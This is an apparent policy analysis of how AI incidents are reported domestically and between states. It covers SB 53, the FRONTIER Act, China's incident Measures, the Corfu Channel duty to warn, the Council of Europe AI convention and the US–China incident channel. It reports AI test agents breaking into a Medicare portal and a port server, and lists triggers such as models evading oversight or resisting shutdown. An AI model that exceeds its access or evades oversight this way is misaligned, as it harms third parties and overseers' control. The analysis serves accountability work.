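Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has so far changed neither statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Regulators were also to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard, according to Edwards's *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute, and by June the effort to override state laws had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

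Reports could also go to the federal government instead of California. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an adequate substitute for California's reporting rules, and a developer may then comply with the federal version.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Its reporting deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), were the same as California's. They then split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the incident reporting rules, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July and was still waiting for a hearing there in mid-September, according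 to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The act would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan has since begun reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte has not signed on. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the bill's chances, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI and could veto it.

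A shorter bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, addresses the problem more directly. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists triggers that include attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which could share the reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The published outline does not include a requirement to notify foreign governments.

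If this bill had been law in the summer, and the Medicare breach had counted as evading oversight, Commerce would have had a report by 19 August, a week after the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach. The United States would then have known about the breach for 22 days before the email to Services Australia. Without a rule on onward notification, a domestic reporting law would have replaced withholding by the developer with withholding by its government.

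### China

China's main reporting rule is a cybersecurity rule that also covers AI developers. The Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to "network operators", a term that includes any company providing an AI service online in China. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications on them, and that negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, a software defect or human error, so the Measures, unlike the American rules, do not require a break-in.

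The Measures sort incidents into four grades, and the duty to report begins at the second-lowest. Incidents at that level include leaks of more than a million people's personal data and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Ordinary operators must report to the regulator's provincial office within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure must report to the police and their sector's supervising authority within one hour. The first report can omit causes that are still unclear, but a full report is due within 30 days of the end of the response. Companies that conceal an incident face heavier penalties, while those that took proper precautions and reported on time may get leniency.

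On paper this is far quicker than anything in the United States, but it may not cover harm abroad. If a Chinese developer's agent had disabled the booking server in Country B, the developer's own network would still be working normally, and the losses would have fallen on foreign shipping companies. The grading criteria concern effects on China, so it is doubtful that a foreign harbour would count. Near misses are not covered either, because the definition requires harm.

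China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI fill little of the gap. Providers must report illegal content to the authorities when they find it, but the rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research that the public cannot use, which would include an experimental agent like OpenAI's.

Several leading Chinese developers also release their models for anyone to download. When a company in a third country runs such a model as an agent, that company has the activity logs. If an incident occurs, the Chinese developer may never learn of it, in which case nobody in China can report it to the government.

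However, Chinese officials who already suspect a problem need a reporting rule less than American officials do, because China's 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies request data for national security or criminal investigations.

The same law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. Rules on software flaws, also from 2021, forbid passing unpublished details of a flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the maker of the product. In the port example, a Chinese developer could describe the flaw in the booking software to the company that sells it, but perhaps not to the port authority that was running it. "Important data", meaning data whose misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, needs a security assessment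 before export. The state secrets law, which the legislature revised in 2024, applies on top of these rules. It is broad enough to cover technical and economic information, and it now also protects "work secrets", meaning official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if released.

None of this flatly bans a developer from warning foreigners. A first-day note to the port authority with only the urgent facts might well be legal under Chinese law. But the developer's lawyers could not be sure, and the penalties for a mistake are severe, so the cautious course is to ask the authorities first, which takes time and leaves the decision to the government. The government itself is free to share. The Data Security Law lets Chinese authorities answer foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, and an incident channel between Washington and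 Beijing would depend on the same discretion.

| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary practices | Organisations that train or test agents | Control incidents and near misses | No legal deadline | Victims; NIST and NSA centres | Foreign victims not excluded; foreign governments unaddressed |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | Unaddressed; foreign governments not among the listed recipients |
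| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Much as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Unaddressed |
| China, incident reporting Measures | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above a damage threshold | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, sector authority and police | Government: at its discretion. Developer: some data and flaws forbidden without approval |

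### What each system tends to withhold

The US federal government usually does not know about incidents at American developers. Developers have no federal duty to report them, the voluntary channel opened only in October, and the reporting thresholds in California and New York are so high that every incident described so far probably falls below them. A report made to California reaches the federal government only if a state official decides to send it. As Michael's notification system receives more reports, the federal government should learn of more incidents that it then does not disclose to other countries, because the officials who receive the reports will have no duty to tell anyone abroad.

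American developers, by contrast, are generally free to share information about incidents. No general rule required OpenAI to ask permission before it wrote to Canberra. But that freedom lasts only as long as the government chooses not to restrict it. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models, and the company complied within hours, as IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* recounts. The order covered use of the models, not information about incidents, but it suggests that a developer would quickly stop sharing such information if Washington told it to.

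When an incident involving a Chinese developer does serious harm in China, officials there should know within hours, and other countries then depend on those officials to tell them. When the harm is abroad, the Chinese government may have received no report, and the developer that holds the logs has good legal reasons to say nothing without approval. Beijing could then honestly tell Country B that it knows of no incident. Country B would do better to name the developer and ask the Chinese government to authorise the release of a few specific facts. If the developer is American, Country B can write to the company directly.

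## What international law obliges a home state to tell others

No general treaty in force requires a government to tell another government about an AI incident as such. States have agreed to notify each other of disease outbreaks, air accidents and nuclear accidents, but those agreements would cover an AI incident only if it caused an event of that kind. A new treaty would not oblige a home state that stayed out of it to report incidents, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not consented to it.

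Customary international law binds even states that have not signed a treaty. It consists of practices that states generally follow because they accept them as legally required. Most of it is unwritten, so lawyers reconstruct it from judgments, government statements and the work of expert bodies. It includes a duty to warn other states of danger, and the leading case on that duty is about naval mines.

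### The duty to warn

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had done nothing to warn the ships. The judges reasoned that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states.

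The judgment depended on what the government knew. The court refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory, but it accepted circumstantial evidence because a victim can't collect direct proof in territory another state controls. It added that a state asked for an explanation cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to describe what it did to find out. Country B is in much the same position as Britain was, because it has only a few server logs and no access to the developer.

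It is less clear how far the principle extends beyond mines. The court also relied on "elementary considerations of humanity" and on the freedom of shipping. A narrow reading would limit the duty to deadly physical hazards, while a broad one would extend it to any serious violation of another state's rights that a government knows about and could warn of.

### Due diligence when the government does not know

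A government that does not know about an incident cannot warn other states, but under the standard of due diligence it may still be at fault for not knowing. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law, gives the fullest account of that standard in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

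Due diligence requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that none occurs. The Commission describes it as the care expected of a good government, and more hazardous activities require more care. A state has to identify dangerous activities within its jurisdiction, learn about them and keep up with technological change. Weak domestic laws are a poor excuse. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships built in Britain for the Confederacy, the tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend inadequate laws. After a fire at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough.

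By that standard, the US government can at least be criticized for probably not knowing about the Medicare breach, since no federal law required OpenAI to report it. But there are good counterarguments. A state is not responsible for consequences that no properly informed observer could have foreseen, and it was easier in June 2026 than it is now to argue that nobody expected a test agent to break into a foreign government's server. The breach also did little damage, and the duty of care is proportionate to the danger. No court has held that due diligence requires a government to make AI developers report incidents.

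The ICJ applied the standard to notification in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about factories on a shared river. The court confirmed that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from doing significant damage to another state's environment. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mills, but that duty came from a treaty between the two countries. In 2015, in two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court found a similar duty in general international law, under which a state must notify and consult its neighbour if an environmental assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm.

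These judgments concern planned projects that need a permit. OpenAI needed no permit to run its agent, so no permit review prompted US officials to assess the risk to Australia and notify its government before the breach.

### The 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm

The International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm come closest to a general rule on what one state must tell another about a dangerous activity, but they are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who guided the drafting, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly only took note of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. An article therefore binds a state only so far as it reflects customary law, and whether several of them do is disputed.

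Four of the articles would matter most after an AI incident:

| Article | What it provides | Difficulty in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | A state that has been told nothing may send a documented request. The other state must give reasons if it refuses, and then consult | The affected state needs evidence before it can ask |
| 12 | States exchange, in good time, available information that helps to prevent harm | The government may have no information |
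| 14 | A state may withhold data vital to national security, industrial secrets and intellectual property, but must share as much as possible | The state that holds the data decides what is vital |
| 17 | A state must notify others of an emergency immediately and by the fastest means it has | A small breach may not be an emergency |

Article 12 would cover near misses, because it depends on risk, not damage. The duty also continues after the activity ends if something dangerous is left behind. The Commission had nuclear waste in mind, but the small program the agent left on the port's server is a fair analogy.

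The secrecy exception in Article 14 is limited. According to the International Law Commission, a state that withholds information should still provide, for example, a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. That description would cover most of what Country B needs on the first day. The Commission also presents Article 14 as an exception to the ordinary duties to inform other states and the public, and does not mention the emergency duty in Article 17. On this explanation, secrecy is a weak ground for failing to report an emergency at all, although a government could argue that Article 14 is worded generally enough to cover emergencies.

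The greatest obstacle is Article 1, which limits the whole set to activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, such as a change in interest rates that hurts a neighbour's economy. But it went further than that aim required by specifying that the activity itself must have a physical quality that causes the harm. A chemical plant plainly has such a quality, but it is debatable whether a program that sends commands to a distant server does.

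The articles also place the duties on the "State of origin", which may not be the developer's home state. It is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. Territory is the main criterion. In the port case the staff were in Country A and the computers in Country C, so both could be states of origin, and the Commission expects states with overlapping jurisdiction to comply individually and, where appropriate, jointly. Country B could therefore also write to Country C, which has less information but may have less reason to withhold it.

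### A disabled hospital and a set of copied files

Suppose a developer in Country A is testing two agents. One gets into a hospital's network in Country B and disables the patient records and laboratory system, which forces operating theatres to close and harms several patients. The other copies non-public files from a government server, roughly as in the Medicare case.

The hospital incident easily meets the threshold of significant harm. The International Law Commission defines this as a real and measurable detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property, which must be more than detectable but need not be serious. This is far lower than California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The "physical consequences" test is harder to meet. Country B would argue that injuries to patients are physical consequences, and that the drafters had matters like interest rates in mind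 when they wrote the limit. Country A would answer that the agent sent only data, and that the harm came from the hospital's dependence on its computers. Country B has the better argument but is not certain to win.

The case for a duty to notify is much weaker when files have only been copied. The articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, and a government still has its files after they are copied. If the files contained medical records, copying them could count as harm to persons, but not through physical consequences. Country B would have to rely on the broader principle from *Corfu Channel* and show that the intrusion violated its rights. Governments disagree about whether such an intrusion violates a state's rights, even when another state's agencies carry it out. France regards unauthorised entry into its systems as a breach of sovereignty, while the United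 Kingdom denies that any such specific rule exists.

What the government of Country A knew matters equally in both cases. It would hear about a closed hospital from the news within hours, but it might not know that one of its own developers caused the closure. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. The law of state responsibility treats the acts of regional authorities as acts of the state, so a report held by California's Office of Emergency Services might arguably count as knowledge of the United States, even if no federal official had seen it. This gives governments a reason not to collect incident reports, because collecting them creates duties to warn, while a government that collects none can plead ignorance and would face only the vaguer standard of due diligence.

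Country A is also not responsible for everything its companies do. Under separate articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission finished in 2001, a private firm's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the firm acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Supervising a developer or buying its products is not enough. Both intrusions would therefore normally be the developer's acts, not Country A's, unless, for instance, the agent was carrying out an assignment for Country A's military. Where private firms run a dangerous activity, the Commission limits the state's own duty to setting and applying suitable rules.

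A state can nevertheless be responsible for its own failure, as Albania was. If Country A knew that the agent was still active in the hospital and sent no warning, the failure to warn is its own, whoever built the agent. If it ordered the developer to keep silent, the order is an act of the state and also shows that officials knew. A prohibition is therefore legally the easiest of the three situations to condemn, but probably the hardest to prove, because the order is likely to be secret.

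### The Framework Convention on AI

One treaty deals with AI directly. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The convention is written as a binding agreement but is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The convention enters into force more than three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Even if four more ratified in December 2026, it would not apply before April 2027.

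The United States, the home state in the Medicare case, has signed the convention but not ratified it. Australia, the affected state, helped to draft the text but has not signed it. China has not signed either, and because it did not take part in the drafting, it could join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It would be a stretch to argue that keeping quiet about one server intrusion defeats the purpose of a human rights convention. The article also says the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly signals support, and governments gain in reputation from signing without having to change much at home.

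If the convention enters into force, Article 25(2) provides that parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause expressly includes risks that arise in research and in the private sector. The convention's general exemption for systems still in development does not apply to this clause, so, unlike much of the legislation in the home states, it could cover an unreleased agent like OpenAI's.

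But the words "as appropriate" let each government decide what to send and when, so sharing under the treaty still depends on consent. The clause sets no deadline and does not require a first message about an incident. Its subject matter narrows it further, since a disabled hospital affects the right to life but a blocked booking system at a port might not significantly affect any human right.

The convention does not cover matters of national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the security exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, including a private company, but only to the extent that the activity relates to national security. A system with both military and civilian uses remains covered for its civilian uses. On that reading, Country A could not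 exclude an ordinary commercial test merely because the result later interested its intelligence agencies. It could still withhold the result without relying on the exclusion, by deciding that sharing it was not "appropriate".

The convention also lets each party choose whether to apply its principles to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway has promised to apply the principles, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the convention's effectiveness.

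### Does a duty to warn about AI already exist?

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes a view common among international lawyers, that AI needs no new law because existing rules, including those on state responsibility, are technology-neutral and already cover it. In *Corfu Channel*, the court asked whether a government knew of a danger to others that came from its territory and whether it could have warned them. The argument for applying this test to AI is that nothing in it depended on the hazard being a mine. Anyone who accepts the test for a minefield therefore needs a reason to reject it for an AI agent that is shutting down hospitals.

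The opposing position is that international law does not yet govern AI adequately or clearly. Sceptics can point to how governments have treated cyber operations. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, recommended that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by digital means. This is almost the rule from *Corfu Channel*, but the group listed it as a voluntary norm. That does not cancel a legal duty, but it suggests that several governments were reluctant to call the norm binding. Even those who accept the duty cannot say how soon a government must disclose a danger, how much it must disclose or how serious the danger must be. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, observe that many current initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and they propose a new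 treaty with concrete obligations.

Each view seems right about some incidents. When a government knows that an agent from its territory is endangering lives abroad, as in the hospital case, and a short message would help, there is a strong case that it already has a duty to send one. That case weakens quickly as the danger becomes less physical or the government's knowledge less certain, and there may be no duty to report copied files. Most of the known incidents of 2026 are closer to the copied files case than to the hospital case.

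### What a court or countermeasures could achieve

The ICJ can hear even a strong claim against a state only if that state consents. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. To sue either state, Country B would need a specific treaty that sends the dispute to the court. The Framework Convention does not do this, because it only requires parties to negotiate or agree on another peaceful means.

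Where the court does have jurisdiction, it is slow. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina sued Uruguay in May 2006 and received a judgment in April 2010. The court declared that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform but awarded no compensation. The court can order urgent interim measures, but it took about ten weeks to refuse Argentina's request for them. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain won damages in 1949, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. The court also cannot easily make states disclose secrets. Britain withheld naval orders in *Corfu Channel* on grounds of secrecy, and the judges declined to draw conclusions from the refusal.

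The General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. An opinion would not bind Country A, but it could settle whether the duty to warn covers AI agents, which would help in later disputes. The Assembly requested the court's opinion on climate change in March 2023 and received it in July 2025.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention contain a more suitable procedure. If two states can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. If one refuses to appoint its member, the UN Secretary-General names a single person to act as the commission. The states would only have to consider the findings in good faith, and without a treaty none of this is compulsory. Fact-finding would still suit AI incidents, because the disputes that follow them are usually mainly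 about what happened.

Countermeasures are quicker, and a determined government could take them within weeks. A wronged state may temporarily stop performing one of its obligations to the state that wronged it, to make that state comply. Country B might suspend part of a trade or data agreement until Country A explains what it knows. Country B must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and the measure must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when Country A complies. But if Country A turns out to have known nothing and to have broken no duty, Country B will itself be in breach, and it cannot rule this out without the information it is trying to obtain. Small countries would also hesitate to start such a dispute with the United States or China. Unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cancelling a government contract with the developer, avoid the legal risk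 because they require no prior wrong.

The easiest way to use the customary rules is to send a diplomatic note. Country B can send Country A the relevant times and addresses from the port's server logs, name the developer it suspects, and ask whether the agent is still active. Once Country A receives the note, it can no longer claim to be unaware of the incident, and after *Corfu Channel* it would be legally inadequate to reply only that it knows nothing. The note gives a government that did not know a reason to ask its developer, and it forces one that had stayed silent to either answer or put a false or evasive reply on record. The note probably won't produce the facts if Country A has forbidden its developer to speak, but Country B could send it on the first day and it would be useful evidence later.

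## Voluntary channels between governments, and the limits of consent

A diplomatic note helps only once the affected state suspects something. A standing channel could bring the news sooner, because the home state would know whom to call and would not have to wait to be asked. Governments have set up several arrangements that might serve this purpose, but none obliges a government to pass on news of a particular incident.

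### The channel between Washington and Beijing

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the United States and China held no official talks on AI for more than two years after May 2024. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, as part of trade talks between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng.

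At their summit in Washington later that week, the two leaders added a channel for incidents. The American fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, has one sentence on the channel: the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text in UDN's *計畫11月再見面 美中AI對話將討論什麼* is equally short and differs mainly in using "AI" instead of "SI".

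Neither sentence requires anyone to send anything, sets a deadline or names the office responsible on each side. Stan (2026) observes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet also doesn't define "incident". Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats. A breach like the one at the Medicare portal would probably not meet that threshold.

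Two days after the summit, Trump told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up." He was talking about the American lead in AI, which he put at a year or more, according to the Associated Press report in Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He didn't mention incident warnings, but these are hard to separate from information about that lead, since a detailed account of how an agent broke into a server also shows what the model can do.

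Bessent has been more encouraging. In September he said he wanted to discuss protocols so that the two sides could agree on the main risks, including runaway agents, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. On 10 November he described a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government's September sentence included the word "serious". Bessent's statement also does not commit either side to warning the other.

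The most demanding proposal came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. It argued that the November talks should settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. The commentary, which Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished, also warned against leaving the mechanism as a verbal agreement. A broadcaster's commentary doesn't commit the Chinese government, and Washington would probably resist penalties for failing to report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

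### What November settled

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement. In his reported remarks, Bessent did not specify what would trigger an incident warning.

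The AI dialogue was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November, but public reports do not establish whether officials met that day, and no agreed trigger has appeared. According to 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, sources told the South China Morning Post in October that negotiators wanted only a basic framework before Shenzhen and would work out the operating details later. The lack of a trigger is therefore less of a failure than it may seem.

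The choice of trigger will determine how many incidents the channel covers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare breach would fit Triolo's trigger but not Chan's.

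An undated policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes that a government report any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. The report would include the nature of the failure and whether the developer had contained it. Delaying ships at Country B's port for a morning might well cost more than $200,000. The memo gives governments 48 hours from the incident to report it, but OpenAI had no record of the Medicare breach until day 54, so the period would have to start when somebody discovers the incident. Triolo adds that both governments first need rules requiring their own companies to report, and neither has adequate ones for harm abroad.

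Even with a good trigger, the channel would connect only two governments. Country B would learn nothing from it unless one of them chose to pass the warning on.

### The institute network and the reporting frameworks

A wider group of governments cooperates through national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten founding members launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have mostly developed testing methods and run joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025.

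When governments first announced plans for the network in May 2024, the British government said that cooperation would include monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. This statement of intent created no duty to notify. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach from within the Australian government, nine days after OpenAI's email. The American institute may not have known about the breach either, so the case doesn't show that a member withheld information. But the testing institutes in the network can't share information that no developer has given them. Institutes that get early access to models also normally accept confidentiality terms, which may prevent them from sharing what they learn with foreign counterparts.

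In 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima Process. The code asks developers, among other things, to work towards sharing information about incidents. Since February 2025 the G7's reporting framework has had the OECD collect and publish companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to pledge to respond.

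The questionnaire covers procedures, so a developer can truthfully explain how it handles incidents without mentioning that one of its agents broke into a foreign server. The answers still have some use after an incident, because an affected government can compare what the developer did with what it had said it would do.

The OECD's common reporting framework, also from February 2025, is a template for recording individual incidents. It has 29 criteria, covering such things as what happened, what harm resulted and what kind of system was involved. Seven are mandatory in the sense that a record is incomplete without them, but no government or company has to submit a record. A shared template would still help in the port case, where the developer has seen an unexplained burst of traffic from its agent and the harbour master has seen a booking system fail. If both recorded the time and the system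 affected in the same form, somebody could match the two records.

### Singapore asks the developers

Singapore approached the companies directly. On 13 October 2026 K. Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, said that his government, along with several others, wanted the leading AI companies to report without delay what they knew about an incident. Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. It offered no deadline, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

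The promise depends heavily on the word "confident". OpenAI spent the 29 days before its email to Canberra validating the facts, and it could say it needed a similar delay to become confident. Lehane reasonably pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know as soon as the company does. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both.

Anthropic signed an agreement with the Singapore government that covers technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. It doesn't give Singapore priority access to unreleased models, such as the one the Medicare agent ran on. Agreeing to help respond to an incident also doesn't oblige a company to report it. The published account of the agreement includes no deadline for notices.

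These arrangements bypass the home state, so they can continue even if it shares nothing, but a ban on companies sharing information would stop them. As in Australia, they also depend on the company's interest in the country. OpenAI, for example, has a $300 million commitment in Singapore.

| Channel | Who informs whom | What they have undertaken to send | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Each government informs the other | Nothing specific | None published |
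| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes inform each other | No compulsory incident notices; mostly testing methods and results | None |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Developers inform the public through the OECD | Answers about how they manage risks | None for individual incidents |
| OECD common framework | Whoever chooses to record an incident | Nothing; it supplies a template | None |
| OpenAI's promise to Singapore | Developer informs affected bodies | An alert about an incident | Immediately, once the company is confident |
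| Anthropic's agreement with Singapore | Developer and government inform each other | Technical exchanges, including on incident response | None reported |

### When a government gains by reporting

A simple condition helps to explain when a government will use a voluntary channel. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how any government behaves. Suppose a state knows about an incident and reports it when

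r + p·s > c

Here r is the value of the information the state can expect in return, p is the chance that the incident will come out anyway, s is the harm to the state if it is caught concealing the incident, and c is the harm to the state from disclosing it. If r = 2, s = 20 and c = 10, the state reports only if 2 + 20p is greater than 10, so p must exceed 0.4, and a government that puts the chance of exposure at one in four will not report.

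The result is worse for a small affected state. The United States and China can at least hope for warnings from each other, but Country B has no frontier developers and may have little information to offer in return. If r falls to zero, p must exceed 0.5.

Severity alone need not lead a government to hide an incident. If an incident is twice as serious and both s and c double, the threshold rises only from 0.4 to 0.45. Consent fails badly when the harm from disclosure (c) grows but the penalty for concealment (s) doesn't. With c = 25 and s still at 20, the state stays silent even if exposure is certain. This could easily happen with an incident that reveals a valuable military capability.

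How much a state loses by being caught also depends on whether anyone can prove concealment. A government whose law doesn't require developers to report can usually say it did not know. If this excuse cuts s from 20 to 5, the state again never reports, because 2 + 5p cannot reach 10. Domestic reporting rules would therefore give the government something to pass on and make a plea of ignorance harder to believe. Better detection by outsiders would raise p.

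The condition assumes that a government weighs gains and losses as a single person would, but no government does. The official who would have to admit a failure this week may not be in office when a journalist uncovers it three years later, and so will give s very little weight.

### What makes disclosure expensive

Loss of secrecy is the most obvious risk of sharing. A warning to a rival may describe a flaw that the rival could exploit, or reveal how the home state's agencies learned of the incident. Even a report with no classified material could help a competitor judge how far ahead the developer is. Trump's remarks suggest that he would give this risk a lot of weight.

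A government may also withhold information to protect commercial advantage. If it has spent years promoting its AI companies abroad, it will hesitate to tell foreign customers that one of their products escaped its controls, particularly if a foreign competitor is bidding for the same contracts. The developer will probably be the first to make this argument to its government.

Liability matters because the port authority could use a notice as evidence in a suit against the developer, and Country B could use it to show that Country A knew about the danger, which is the central question in a *Corfu Channel* claim. Governments can reduce this risk by blaming the company, as Bessent did in September when he said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. A government can then report an incident without admitting fault itself, but the developer has more reason to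 keep the incident from the government.

A government may also fear that other countries will respond to a report with restrictions. Bessent has already spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. If Beijing reported through the new channel that a popular Chinese model had disabled a hospital, American officials would have a new argument for banning Chinese models. A promise not to base new restrictions on a report might help, but a government would find it hard to keep if the model were still dangerous.

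### The originator's veto

A government that receives a warning may not be free to use it. Under a rule known as originator control, intelligence services share material on the condition that the recipient won't pass it on without the supplier's permission. If American intelligence told Australia about a faulty agent that had also reached Country B's port, Australia would need American permission to warn Country B, and might need it even to tell its own hospitals.

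The rule exists because intelligence services would otherwise share much less. The British government fought to keep seven paragraphs based on American intelligence out of a published judgment about Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. It argued that publication would damage intelligence cooperation. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, largely because an American court had already made similar findings public. Parliament later restricted the courts' power to order disclosures of this kind in order to protect the rule.

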